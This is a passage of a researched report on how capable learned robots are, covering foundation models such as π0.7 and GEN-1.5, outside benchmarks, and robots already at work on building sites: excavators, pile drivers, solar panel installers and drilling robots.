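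Developers can reduce the problem by including failures in the training data. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on poor demonstrations and on recordings of earlier models failing, and labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. Without the labels, the model would tend to blend good and bad technique. When the robot works, its instructions always specify quality 5 and no mistakes. In *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, thinks Generalist's robots may correct themselves because people's fumbles and second attempts were left in the training recordings.

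Reinforcement learning is another remedy. The robot attempts the task many times, and training makes the movements that led to success more likely. Physical Intelligence used this method to train separate specialist models for making espresso, folding boxes and folding laundry. It then added recordings of that practice to the training data for π0.7, a single general model. Without fine-tuning, π0.7 roughly matched each specialist's success rate, and it folded more laundry and boxes per hour than the specialists did.

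### Holson's household challenges

In September 2025, Holson set robot makers fifteen household tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, such as getting through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out and using a key. He expected the hardest to take a year or 18 months. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that it had done most of the fifteen tasks.

Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its model at the time on each task, using under nine hours of data for most tasks. On average, the robots completed the whole task in 52% of attempts and scored 72% on task progress, which gives credit for partial completion. The comparison model, which had no robot training before fine-tuning, completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress.

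This is a better test than most because someone outside the company chose the tasks. The researchers also said they had not done everything they could to raise the success rate. But the company scored its own attempts, and Understanding AI reports that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. Scientific American reports that it completed eleven tasks, while Understanding AI reports ten. Two of the gold-medal tasks were physically impossible for the robot. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool.

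Holson was most surprised that the robots had no force sensors. He had expected spreading peanut butter and inserting a key to require them. The model can infer force from a camera on the robot's wrist, which shows its rubber fingertips bending and the bread squashing under the knife. This weakens Rodney Brooks's argument that robots need touch data to become dexterous, at least where a camera can see the contact.

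The trial gives little evidence of whether the robot could do the same tasks with other objects or in other settings. Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. Holson himself thinks the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock.

### Tasks the robots had not practised

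Companies published much more evidence on transfer in 2026. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a test in which a model folded T-shirts using a pair of heavy industrial arms. All the laundry data came from a much smaller robot, and the big arms had to move quite differently. The model succeeded as often as expert operators who were folding with the big arms for the first time. This is impressive because those operators had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience, although a first attempt on an awkward machine is a fairly low bar.

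The same model tried to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a long search of the training data, the researchers found only two of their own recordings involving an air fryer, both of a robot closing one, plus some from a public dataset. Given only the instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used those spoken instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, after which the robot could do the task without a coach. This is an appealing way to teach robots on a building site, since a foreman could explain a job without operating the robot.

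Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It followed them much more often than the company's earlier models did. It was also better at following instructions that contradicted its training, such as to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. Earlier models had tended to repeat the usual routine whatever the instruction.

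The latest teaching method requires no further training. A user records a task once and puts the recording into the model's input alongside the live camera images, as someone might show a chatbot an example of the answer they want. Generalist and Skild both published results with this method in August 2026.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports tests on ten short tasks, including opening jars, working zippers and taking money out of a wallet. A single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds gave an average success rate of 59%. Ten small adjustments to the model, using about five minutes of data per task, raised it to 83%. The robot also improvised. Its model had been fine-tuned on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, but when given a dustpan, the robot used it to lift the block and tip it in.

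Generalist did not check which of the ten tasks resembled its training data, so some may not have been very new. Skild raises this objection to earlier work and says that its S1 model handled much longer tasks that it had never trained on. These tasks lasted up to ten minutes and included potting a plant, cooking pancakes and making pour-over coffee. The robot began potting the plant eleven minutes after a person started recording the demonstration.

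Skild also trained two versions of the model on the same 100,000 hours of data, one that took a video as its instruction and one that took words. On unseen tasks, the video version succeeded 66% of the time and the word version 9%. With only 1,000 hours of data and familiar tasks, the word version had done better, by 53% to 43%. Fine-tuning still works better than prompting with a video if there are enough demonstrations. A word-prompted model needed fine-tuning on about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match the results from one video, and reached 86% with 2,000.

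The 66% is the average success rate on individual steps. A person intervened after each failure so that the robot could attempt the next step. If a robot had a 66% chance at each of ten steps, it would finish the whole task unaided less than 2% of the time. The true figure could be much higher, because success is probably uneven, with some tasks going well throughout. Skild shows complete ten-minute runs but gives no success rate for whole tasks.

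In a newer test that did count whole tasks, the humanoid maker Figure tried its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026, where its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. This may be the best single indication of how well robots transfer skills to new places, though Figure, too, ran its own test.

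Independent tests are rare because they are expensive. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that someone has to supply the robot and put everything back after each attempt. It also describes attempts to game RoboArena, a public ranking based on volunteers' comparisons of pairs of models. An outside success rate from April 2026 is much lower than the companies' own. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because such averages depend heavily on which tasks the testers include.

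### Reliable robots and paying customers

Success rates are far higher when the task is narrow. Generalist reported a 99% success rate for GEN-1 on certain simple tasks, up from about 64% for its predecessor, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Each task required about an hour of robot data. An earlier Dyna model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4% and no human help. Rivière and Denain report that Dyna's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and that 99% passed the quality check.

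Companies typically choose jobs with objects that vary little, such as towels and napkins. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot pick boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse. It took about 40 seconds per box, and staff had to train it for five minutes on every new product. Companies look for tasks that vary too much for conventional automation but not too much for current AI, and a half-built factory may not have many of them.

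In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering outside companies a service for fine-tuning its models on their own data. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes several early uses. One partner, Actor, runs a wheel loader with nobody in the cab to fill a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah. Another, Almond, spent four days improving a model that removes rough edges from spacers, which then go into the same type of robot that did the work. Most partners ran the models over the internet, and some had connection problems.

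These examples show that outside engineers can adapt the models quickly, but the company gives no success rates for them. An empty cab also doesn't rule out remote supervision. Physical Intelligence still had no revenue in late October, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026).

### Epoch AI's grades

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain tried to judge robots' abilities more carefully than demonstrations allow by grading them on 14 specific tasks. For each task, they took the best robot of any shape, excluding scripted and teleoperated ones, and assessed its reliability, speed and cost, and how well its skills transferred.

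| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task shown | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills shown, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most abilities shown with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
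| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking varied warehouse items, manoeuvring underwater |

All three navigation tasks are in the top two grades, but only one of the other eleven tasks is. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off without failing, which is much like the earlier argument about contact. Warehouse picking, the one other task in those grades, succeeds because it is simple and the warehouse can be arranged around the robot.

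They found that developers rarely demonstrated transfer, with laundry and tidying the main exceptions, and advised readers not to assume it unless a test had shown it. Transfer matters commercially because a robot that can do only one fixed task has to compete with conventional machines, which are usually better at it. A robot without transfer can work in a warehouse, but Rivière and Denain say that it can't work on a construction site, because the site keeps changing.

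Furniture assembly is the task on the list that most resembles installing equipment, and it got the lowest grade. To pass, a robot would have to assemble something like an IKEA dressing table that it had not trained on, take at most four times as long as the average person, and make the result sturdy enough for normal use. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place for a simple shelf. It could handle only one type of plank, the last plank had special handles, and a person drove all the screws.

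Some of these judgements are now out of date, most clearly the one on cooking. Rivière and Denain put cooking in the lowest grade largely because no robot had tried to learn a new recipe from a few examples and people had peeled and cut the ingredients beforehand. Since then, S1 has cooked pancakes from one video, and π0.7 has peeled vegetables and sliced a zucchini. Cooking now fits the second grade better, although neither company has shown a robot making the sandwich, pasta and salad that the full task requires.

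Their observation that the best results on hard tasks still required fine-tuning is also out of date, because π0.7 roughly matches fine-tuned specialists without it. The evidence for taking out the trash has improved too, since π0.7 can replace the bag in a bin, which no robot had been shown doing as of February. But the task also includes carrying the bag to an outdoor bin, so the grade probably still holds. Transfer is no longer rarely shown, since several companies have now measured it, but it remains unreliable, judging by Figure's 56%.

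The furniture grade looks more likely to be right. Skild shows its robot assembling a kit and part of a skateboard, which is some progress on putting unfamiliar parts together but still far from building sturdy furniture with screws and tools.

### What trades work would add

Nearly all of these tests take a few minutes and involve light objects in plain view, on a table or in an ordinary room. Work in the trades often requires more force, more kinds of tools, access to cramped spaces and hours of steady progress.

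A robot can infer force from camera images when handling bread, but a tight nut looks almost the same as a loose one. Strength is also a problem for some machines. Understanding AI quotes an analyst who says Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs 10 minutes to cool down.

The robots in the π0.7 tests all used simple two-fingered grippers. They could hold a knife or a peeler, but the tests included no wrenches or drills. According to 极客公园, Generalist connected its GEN-1 model to an electric screwdriver and several other tools in July 2026. A robot may therefore not need to grip a tool the way a person does. Work in cramped spaces has been studied even less. When Rivière and Denain wrote, no robot had attempted their full test of connecting cables inside a PC case.

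Holson's second set of challenges covers some of these gaps. It consists of fifteen harder tasks, proposed in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* in January 2026. One is to drive a nail flush with the wood using an ordinary hammer, which takes speed and a very strong grip. Another is to help a person carry a coffee table through a door, with the robot walking backwards and opening the door. The hardest may be putting on a duvet cover, for which Holson allows 46 minutes, ten times as long as he took himself.

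In early September, more than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the new tasks. Most of the first set had been solved in half that time. That suggests the new tasks really are harder, but companies may not have tried them. Making a bed is one of the easier new tasks, for example, and robots have already done it in other tests.

None of the challenges lasts nearly as long as a shift. Models have short memories because robots produce more sensor data than a model can keep available. π0.7 takes in at most six past images from each camera, one second apart. GEN-1.5 has 30 seconds of memory, and a demonstration takes up part of that. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence described a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. It condenses earlier observations into text, and Understanding AI puts its limit at about 15 minutes. Hooking up a production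 machine takes far longer, and the installer has to remember which joints still need a leak test.

Théophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told the newsletter Understanding AI that he expects robotics companies to build skills lasting five to ten minutes and general-purpose AI to plan how to combine them. According to the newsletter, the work probably doesn't divide so neatly, because people often learn something during one step that changes the whole plan. An electrician who finds a duct in the way of her conduit has to rethink the route as well as the next bend.

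Early tests by the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give both sides some support. The researchers had general-purpose AI models supervise a vision-language-action model and decide when to overrule it. On tasks the robot model could already do, the combination did somewhat worse than the robot model alone, though with the strongest supervisors it came close. Those supervisors helped on tasks the robot model couldn't do alone.

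## What can robots do on building sites today?

Robots on building sites dig, drive piles, lift solar panels and mark out floors, usually with people working beside them. Nearly all are single-task robots, built for one job such as drilling ceilings or printing floor layouts. Robot foundation models are still rare on building sites, with a few early users such as Actor, whose wheel loader runs on Physical Intelligence's models. Humanoids are still in trials.

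### Digging and grading

Bedrock Robotics, which former Waymo engineers founded in 2024, makes a kit that turns an ordinary excavator into an autonomous robot. Excavators with the kit have done paid work with no one at the controls since mid-August 2026, according to *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026). *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) names Sundt Construction and Zachry Construction among the first customers.

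Bedrock Robotics says installers can fit its kit of sensors and a computer to an excavator within a day without permanently altering the machine (Move the Needle, *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service*, 2026). A site manager sets the plan, and the software interprets the surroundings and coordinates the excavator's rotating body, boom, arm and bucket to carry it out. Every scoop changes the shape of the ground, so the software has to keep updating its picture of the site. If a person or an unauthorised object comes too close, the excavator stops until the area is clear, which Bedrock says lets it work without barriers.

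The kit replaces the person in the cab, but people still plan the excavation, organise access and vehicle movements, and maintain the machines.

Almost all public information about this work comes from Bedrock. Move the Needle suggests judging the machines by material moved, operating hours, interruptions and cost, but gives no figures for them. Much of the work so far is bulk earthmoving on open ground. One customer, the contractor Haydon, plans to test trench work, which is harder because the excavator has to follow a set path and profile. A factory needs both kinds of work, since its pipes and cables run through miles of trenches.

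Researchers have measured other autonomous excavators against people, and the people were faster. In *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026), a small-scale test, a robot moved 94.75 kilograms in fifteen scoops over three runs. A professional averaged 6.95 kilograms per scoop and took 32 seconds for each. The rates work out as follows:

Robot: 94.75 kg ÷ 633 seconds = 0.15 kg per second

Professional: 6.95 kg ÷ 32 seconds = 0.22 kg per second

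The robot therefore worked at about 70% of the professional's rate. It was faster than its developers, who managed about 0.11 kilograms per second by teleoperation. The comparison may slightly understate the robot's speed, because its time includes starting up and finishing.

Autonomous excavators fall further behind human operators when an obstacle is in the way. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), an autonomous excavator took about 230 seconds to clear an obstacle, while a licensed operator took about 100. The operator made more digs, but each took much less time than the robot's 40 seconds.

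Buried boulders can make digging irregular. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025) describes 40 attempts to dig out rocks about 0.4 or 0.7 metres across. The robot succeeded in 70% of them, and an operator with about 300 hours of experience in 83%. With small rocks in hard soil, the robot's success rate fell to 50%, compared with the operator's 80%. When the bucket hid a rock, the operator remembered where it was. The robot also had trouble recovering when debris piled up around the rock, while a person would reposition the machine and try from an angle with less debris.

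Slower machines can still be useful if they work longer hours. At the Naruse Dam in Japan, the builder Kajima has had three people control 20 heavy machines from about 400 kilometres away, according to BTW Media's *Unmanned wonders*. The machines stop only to refuel, and in peak season Kajima schedules 70 hours of continuous work.

Kajima's system relies heavily on planning, and using it is closer to running a factory than to replacing excavator operators one at a time. 出石 and 浜本 explain in *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®によるDXソリューション* that planners enter the work area, the number of machines and the thickness of each layer of material, and software produces a detailed timetable. A control system then gives each machine its jobs in order and monitors for departures from the plan.

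Micron's site at Clay needs so much fill that its groundwork may be more like the dam's than an ordinary building site's. 出石 and 浜本 also discuss using the system to prepare land for building.

### Driving piles

The most widely reported piling robots work on solar farms, where crews drive thousands of similar steel posts, called piles, into the ground to support the panels. Built Robotics' RPD 35 is a Caterpillar excavator with a vibrating hammer and racks for up to 224 piles, according to the company's *Technical Specifications* (2026). It finds each position, carries the piles there, drives them and records the result. Without the robot, these are separate steps, and a delay in one can hold up the next.

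When the machine came out, its manufacturer estimated that it could install 300 piles a day with a crew of two, compared with about 100 for a conventional team (pv magazine, 2023). A manufacturer's launch estimate is weak evidence of what crews achieve over a whole project.

There is better evidence that contractors want the machines. Construction Equipment's *Blattner Deploys Robots on Solar Projects* (2025) reports that the solar builder Blattner signed a three-year agreement in September 2025 to use dozens of Built's robots. The robots had by then worked on five Blattner projects, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025). ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects* calls the agreement the first large-scale deployment, about two years after the machine's launch.

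Some labor savings don't require full autonomy. The contractor Mortenson says its pile drivers, which use GPS to monitor each pile, need about half the usual workforce, according to Cadalyst's *Robots are coming to a construction site near you*.

Factory foundations often require different work. The RPD 35 vibrates piles of up to 1,000 pounds into soil, whereas the crews at Clay will have to drill piers into bedrock, so a contractor couldn't simply use the robot there.

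### Solar panels in detail

Installing solar panels is a good test of site robots because two companies have published their rates and one has finished a large job. In March 2026, Maximo, which began at the utility AES, finished installing 100 megawatts of panels at Bellefield, AES's solar and battery complex in California. It started with one robot and ended with four working in parallel, according to PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026).

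Maximo says its current robot can install more than one panel a minute, and that contractors can count on 400 to 500 per shift. The shift figure is presumably per robot, since one panel a minute is 480 in eight hours. Crews installed as many as 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. These figures imply about two people per robot.

They also allow a rough estimate of the labour saved. Maximo collected data from 180,000 installation cycles, which is about the number of panels in 100 megawatts. At 24 panels per person per hour, installing that many panels would take 7,500 hours of work, compared with nearly 15,000 by hand. The real saving was probably smaller, because 24 was the best rate rather than the average. All of these figures come from Maximo.

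Rosendin, an electrical contractor, developed a similar system with the robotics firm ULC Technologies. ENR's *Rosendin Electric Deploys Custom Robots to Install Solar Panels* details which steps the robots took over.

| Step | By hand | With Rosendin's robots |
|---|---|---|
| Carry panels along the row | Workers, over uneven ground | Two carrier robots, each holding 30 to 35 panels |
| Lift a panel onto the rack | Workers, on their shoulders | A robot arm with a suction cup |
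| Check the position | Workers | Workers |
| Drive the screws | One worker, while others hold the panel | Workers |
| Move to the next position | Workers | Robots, after a worker confirms that the panel is mounted |

Each robot carries a map of the site and finds its way with GPS and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The robots take over the most exhausting part of the job, handling panels that weigh 80 to 100 pounds. The crew still fastens the screws and does the final check, where small errors matter most. We would expect this division of work from the argument about contact.

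ULC says its robots could install 600 panels in a ten-hour shift, but that assumes they keep up 60 an hour all day. In one trial, they installed 350 in eight hours with two operators. That is about 44 an hour, or 22 per person, close to Maximo's 24.

The two systems install panels at a similar rate per person, but the companies imply very different gains over manual work. Rosendin compares its robots with a traditional crew that installs 100 to 120 panels in ten hours. If that crew has four people, as Rosendin's crews did before the robots, each person installs about three panels an hour. Maximo's comparison implies a manual rate of just over twelve panels per person per hour. Rosendin's robots therefore look about seven times as productive as manual work, and Maximo's about twice as productive. The sites may have been very different, but a contractor should measure its own crews before relying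 on either multiple.

The effect on a whole project is smaller still. Rosendin says that installing panels accounts for 25% of the labour on a solar project. If robots halve that work, total labour falls by about 12%, and it can fall by no more than 25% even if they eliminate it. In factory construction too, a machine that does only one job can save no more than that job's share of the labour.

### Reinforcing bars, bricks and floor layout

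Fewer output figures are available for machines that work on the building itself. Tying reinforcing bars looks easy to automate, because the bars cross at regular intervals and a camera can see the crossings from above. TyBot, a machine for bridge decks, ties each crossing it finds as it moves along the deck on a rolling gantry, but ironworkers still lay the bars. The gantry suits a long, flat deck better than a foundation full of walls and columns.

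A more flexible robot has so far only been demonstrated. Gasgoo's *LimX Dynamics robots enter construction sites to "work"* (2026) reports that ZINOVA and RIC Robotics used a two-armed robot to assemble formwork and to lay and tie several layers of bars. The slab was scaled down, which probably avoided much of the difficulty of moving full-length steel.

Bricklaying robots have been on building sites for years. *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (Liu and Liu, 2026) mentions the Semi-Automated Mason (SAM), which lays bricks alongside masons, and MULE, which helps workers lift heavy materials. SAM spreads the mortar and places the bricks, while people keep it supplied and finish the joints. These machines matter less for a plant like Micron's, whose structure will be precast concrete.

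Floor layout is more useful to factory builders. Before other trades can start, someone has to mark on the slab where walls, pipes and equipment will go. Workers traditionally do this with tape measures, string and chalk. A layout robot is a small cart with a printer underneath. The cart prints the lines straight from the digital drawings while a surveying instrument on a tripod tracks its position. People still have to prepare the drawings, clear the floor and set up the instrument.

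Layout suits robots unusually well because it requires accuracy but no manipulation. If the cart drifts, the instrument detects the error and the software corrects it.

### Drywall, ceilings and paint

Drywall finishing means covering the joints between wall boards with paste and sanding them smooth. Canvas, a US company, developed a robot arm on a wheeled lift that scans the wall, sprays the paste and sands it. People still hang the boards. Spraying and sanding are easier to automate because the wall stays still and the tool mostly follows its surface.

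Kajima and the Japanese robot maker tmsuk have built prototype robots that install ceilings. tmsuk says several of them work together and can ride a standard elevator between floors. People still do some parts of the job, including the edges, which vary more than the middle because they meet walls and columns.

Shimizu, one of Japan's largest builders, is testing a robot arm that learned to paint by imitating people. Its earlier robots followed scripts, but Shimizu expects the new ones to handle several jobs, according to DECN's *Shimizu Corp. to Full-Scale Implementation of Physical AI* (2026). In July 2026 the arm was still in a field trial to check how well it worked.

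### How far have these machines spread?

The best measure of robot use would be the share of working hours that contractors have handed over to robots. Surveys that record only whether a company has used a robot are much less informative, because they group a contractor that tried one layout printer with one that has a fleet of robotic excavators.

Robot use on building sites seems to be growing from a very low level, based on the available numbers. Bedrock wants at least 100 autonomous machines in commercial operation by 2027, according to *Heavy equipment retrofits set to outpace custom hardware* (O'Shei, 2026). That would be a large fleet for a company whose first excavators began paid work without operators in August, but a small one for the construction industry. The 100 megawatts that Maximo installed at Bellefield equal about 0.2% of the 43.3 gigawatts of large-scale solar that the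 US government expects developers to add in 2026.

Investors are more confident than these numbers alone would justify. Bedrock raised $600 million in October 2026. Gravis Robotics, a Swiss company that also automates heavy equipment, raised $200 million in August (Thibault 2026, *Autonomous equipment tech firm Gravis Robotics raises $200M*). This funding reflects what investors expect the machines to do and doesn't measure how much work they do now.

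Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, says small, adaptable machines for repetitive tasks have had the most success for years, and that this is only beginning to change. Layout printers and the robots that drill ceilings for pipe and cable supports fit that description. It is therefore only partly true that large outdoor machines have spread first, though they seem to be ahead at replacing the main physical work of a job rather than one small step.

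One reason is that a machine already does most of that work. An excavator supplies the force and a person only moves the controls, so Bedrock can automate just the controls. Inside the building, people do most jobs with their hands, so a robot maker also has to supply the arm, the gripper and the vehicle. O'Shei argues that contractors will also accept retrofits more readily than new kinds of vehicle, because they can keep their existing fleets, which their mechanics already know how to service.

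Robots also navigate more easily outdoors, because GPS works well on an open field but poorly inside a steel and concrete shell. Indoor robots also face uneven floors and winding routes that differ from one building to the next. Claims Journal (2018) described this difficulty when Shimizu was testing an earlier generation of machines. Getting robots to do even 10% of the work then looked like a major challenge that might cost too much.

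Outdoor jobs also tend to allow larger errors and require the same movement more often. A bucket can miss its target by several centimetres and still fill up. A solar farm may have hundreds of thousands of nearly identical panels in straight rows, so a company can spread its development costs over many repetitions and collect a lot of data from one site. Few interiors involve as much repetition, although the huge cleanrooms at Clay may come closer than most.

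Single-task robots also become harder to manage as a contractor adopts more kinds of them. Nick Hegeman, Maximo's chief commercial officer, told PV Tech that each kind changes how a contractor plans work, buys materials and moves them around the site. He said a contractor could not go from using no robots to working with ten suppliers at once, and advised builders to start with one. Hegeman sells such a robot, but the problem is real, and a factory involves many more trades than a solar farm.

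### Humanoids on site

The main argument for humanoids in construction is that a robot that could switch between jobs would reduce this problem. Liu and Liu, of Syracuse University, add that tools, stairs, ladders and scaffolding are sized for people, but they say that no humanoids are working on construction sites. Dulanto, Mutis and Hussain (2026) likewise found in *Anthropomorphic Robots in Construction* that humanoids were not yet widely used there, though they submitted their review in early 2025.

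Shimizu's trials come closest. A humanoid with a camera patrols the site of Torch Tower in Tokyo, which will be Japan's tallest building. It follows a set route at one metre per second (Quirke, 2026, *Japan's Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site*). This tests walking on a working site but involves no manipulation. A separate robot arm does the painting, so these trials give no evidence yet that a humanoid can do a tradesperson's job.

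A study by Liu and Liu describes something much more limited than the claim that brought it attention. Syracuse University announced in *Civil and Environmental Engineering Research Team Develops Humanoid Robot* that a robot had "successfully learned and executed 30 distinct construction skills" that workers demonstrated on site.

Five civil engineering students demonstrated 30 actions, including climbing stairs, lifting boxes, pulling cable and painting, in an indoor space measuring 2.8 by 5 metres. Any cart they used held less than 10 kilograms, and they lifted and carried no more than 2. Many building materials weigh far more than that. An ordinary concrete block weighs several times as much.

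"Learned" meant that the robot could copy the movements of a person's body. Software first estimated the positions of the student's joints from video. A neural network then converted each posture into one that the robot, a Unitree G1, could adopt. The researchers used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a controller to follow the sequence of postures. The controller earned rewards for matching the positions and speeds in the sequence while keeping the robot balanced and its feet from slipping. The system did not model tools or materials, so the rewards did not depend on whether a wall got painted or a load reached its destination.

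The researchers tried eight of the 30 actions on the real robot: signalling with a flag, pushing and dragging a wheelbarrow, and five kinds of carrying. The robot reproduced all eight in the laboratory. Liu and Liu refer to a "reliable task success rate" but give no figure for it. They mainly measured how closely the robot followed the target postures. In simulation, its joints were on average 82 millimetres from their target positions.

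Some simulated attempts failed because the robot lost its balance or could no longer follow the movement. The physical robot's three-fingered hand also couldn't hold a concrete block securely, so the study reports only the robot's posture for that action. The study shows that a humanoid can move somewhat like a construction worker without falling over. It provides very little evidence about whether the robot could do the work, since every test was a single short action and none required it to complete a building task.

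Copying workers may not be the best way for a robot to move. People keep heavy loads close to their bodies and avoid reaching too far because their shoulders tire, but a robot has different joints and limits. *Beyond Human-Derived Motion* (2026) examines whether a humanoid could reach the same targets more efficiently with movements designed for its own body.

All3, a London company, showed a four-legged robot called Mantis in December 2026 and plans to use a fleet to assemble buildings in Germany from 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *All3 unveils Mantis, a four-legged building-site robot* (2026). The first named site is a housing development in Koblenz, where All3 controls the project as well as the robot. That should make it easier to arrange the work around the robot than it would be on another company's half-built factory.

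## Can robots install wiring and piping?

Robots can do a few of the steps in installing wiring and piping, mostly near the start of the job. On job sites, they mark out floors and drill holes, and preprogrammed machines weld pipe once a person has lined it up. People still hang the conduit, pull the cable, fit the pipes together and check the result.

The table gives the furthest stage robots have reached at each step. "Paid use" means contractors or factory owners use the machine in their ordinary work. Several of these machines are scripted or need an operator beside them, so paid use doesn't imply autonomy.

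| Trade | Step | Furthest stage for robots | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | Mark positions | Paid use | Prepare the drawings, clear the floor |
| Electrical | Drill | Paid use on ceilings, trials on floors | Set up the machine, deal with blocked holes |
| Electrical | Hang supports | Laboratory | Nearly all of it |
| Electrical | Fit conduit or tray | None known | All of it, with power tools |
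| Electrical | Pull cable | Laboratory, with short cables on a board | Attach, feed and guide the cable while a winch pulls |
| Electrical | Terminate | Paid use for plugs in a battery plant, otherwise laboratory | Strip and fasten nearly all wires |
| Electrical | Test | None known for building wiring | Connect the instruments, interpret the readings |
| Piping | Cut and weld sections in a workshop | Paid use, scripted | Load, align and inspect |
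| Piping | Carry | Hoists and lifts that people control | Rig, steer and secure each piece |
| Piping | Fit up | None known | All of it |
| Piping | Join in place | Paid use, scripted | Prepare and clamp the ends, check the weld |
| Piping | Pressure-test | None known | Isolate the line, fill it, find the leaks |
| Piping | Clean | None known for narrow new lines | Connect the flushing or purging equipment, take samples |

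A survey of contractors found much the same pattern. In BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), 45% of respondents named layout as a use for robots and 35% named scanning or documenting finished work, but no other use got more than 6%. No respondent called robots a standard part of their operations.

In the same survey, 16% of contractors used robots on site regularly, 19% used them selectively and 32% had only piloted one, which adds up to 67%. BuiltWorlds (2026) gave a headline figure of 79% using robots to some degree, up from 29% a year earlier. The remaining 12% had presumably only looked into using them.

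### Drilling from a digital model

Pipes, ducts and cable trays usually hang from anchors in the ceiling, so installers have to drill many holes overhead. The toolmaker Hilti introduced Jaibot, a robot for this job, in October 2020, according to Walls & Ceilings' *Meet Jaibot* (2020).

A designer adds the depth and diameter of each hole to the building's digital model, exports the holes as a list and loads it into Hilti's online system, as EC&M's *How Cobots Are Changing Electrical Job Sites* (2025) explains. On site, a surveying instrument called a total station tracks the robot's position, as with layout robots. The robot then drills the holes within its arm's reach and sends back a record of their locations. An operator sets the machine up and moves it to each new position, which is why Hilti's *BIM-powered robotics for MEP installation* calls it semi-autonomous. Fischer, which makes wall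 and ceiling anchors, has a similar robot called BauBot.

DEWALT and August Robotics have built a machine that drills holes in data centre floors for the bolts that hold server racks in place. It combines a DEWALT drill with August's Lionel, a wheeled robot that has marked out exhibition floors since 2019. Lionel measures each position separately, so a small error at one hole doesn't carry over to the next. Oitzman (2026) reports in *9 weeks to 9 days* that the holes are within about an eighth of an inch of their planned positions. If something blocks the way, the robot tries to reach the hole from another side.

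By January 2026, twelve of these robots had drilled 108,000 holes in a pilot programme, with 99.97% (all but about 32) in the right place. Construction Executive's *DEWALT Unveils New Drilling Robot Designed for Data Centers* (2026) gives drilling times of 80 seconds for a two-inch-deep hole and 180 seconds for an eight-inch-deep one. The cost per hole fell from $65 to about $20. All of these figures come from the manufacturers, who planned a full commercial launch for mid-2026.

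The companies also say that four robots can do in seven to nine days what takes eight or nine weeks by hand. The drilling times make this plausible. A large data centre needs up to 10,000 holes, so each robot would drill for 56 hours if all the holes were shallow and 125 hours if all were deep. To drill for 125 hours in nine days, the robots would have to work about 14 hours a day.

The pilot fleet worked far less intensively than that. Each robot drilled 9,000 holes on average, which comes to 200 to 450 hours of drilling, spread over about a year and ten sites. The machines must have spent most of the year waiting, moving or in storage. A contractor who bought one would need a steady supply of floors to keep it busy.

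August Robotics' *DEWALT® Unveils the World's First Downward Drilling, Fleet-Capable Robot* (2026) claims that the robots cut 80 weeks off one customer's construction timelines. That figure looks like the sum of about eight weeks at each of ten sites. A building opens eight weeks earlier only if all other work had to wait for the drilling, and crews in a chip plant would often have other work to do.

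Drilling suits robots for much the same reasons as layout. The drill is bolted to the machine, so the robot doesn't have to pick anything up. Floors are easier than ceilings because the robot's weight helps push the bit into the concrete. But a robot can't tell from the plan whether the bit will hit a reinforcing bar. When it does, somebody has to decide whether the hole can be moved.

After drilling, an installer has to put an anchor in each hole, tighten it and hang a rod or bracket from it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared-Autonomy Construction Robotic System for Overhead Works*, describe a prototype that does some of these tasks, a two-armed torso on a lift. Early trials showed that the hardware could drill, bolt and anchor. A person operates it remotely using a 3D reconstruction of the surroundings, which the software updates as people and objects move. A safety system steers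 the arms away from obstacles.

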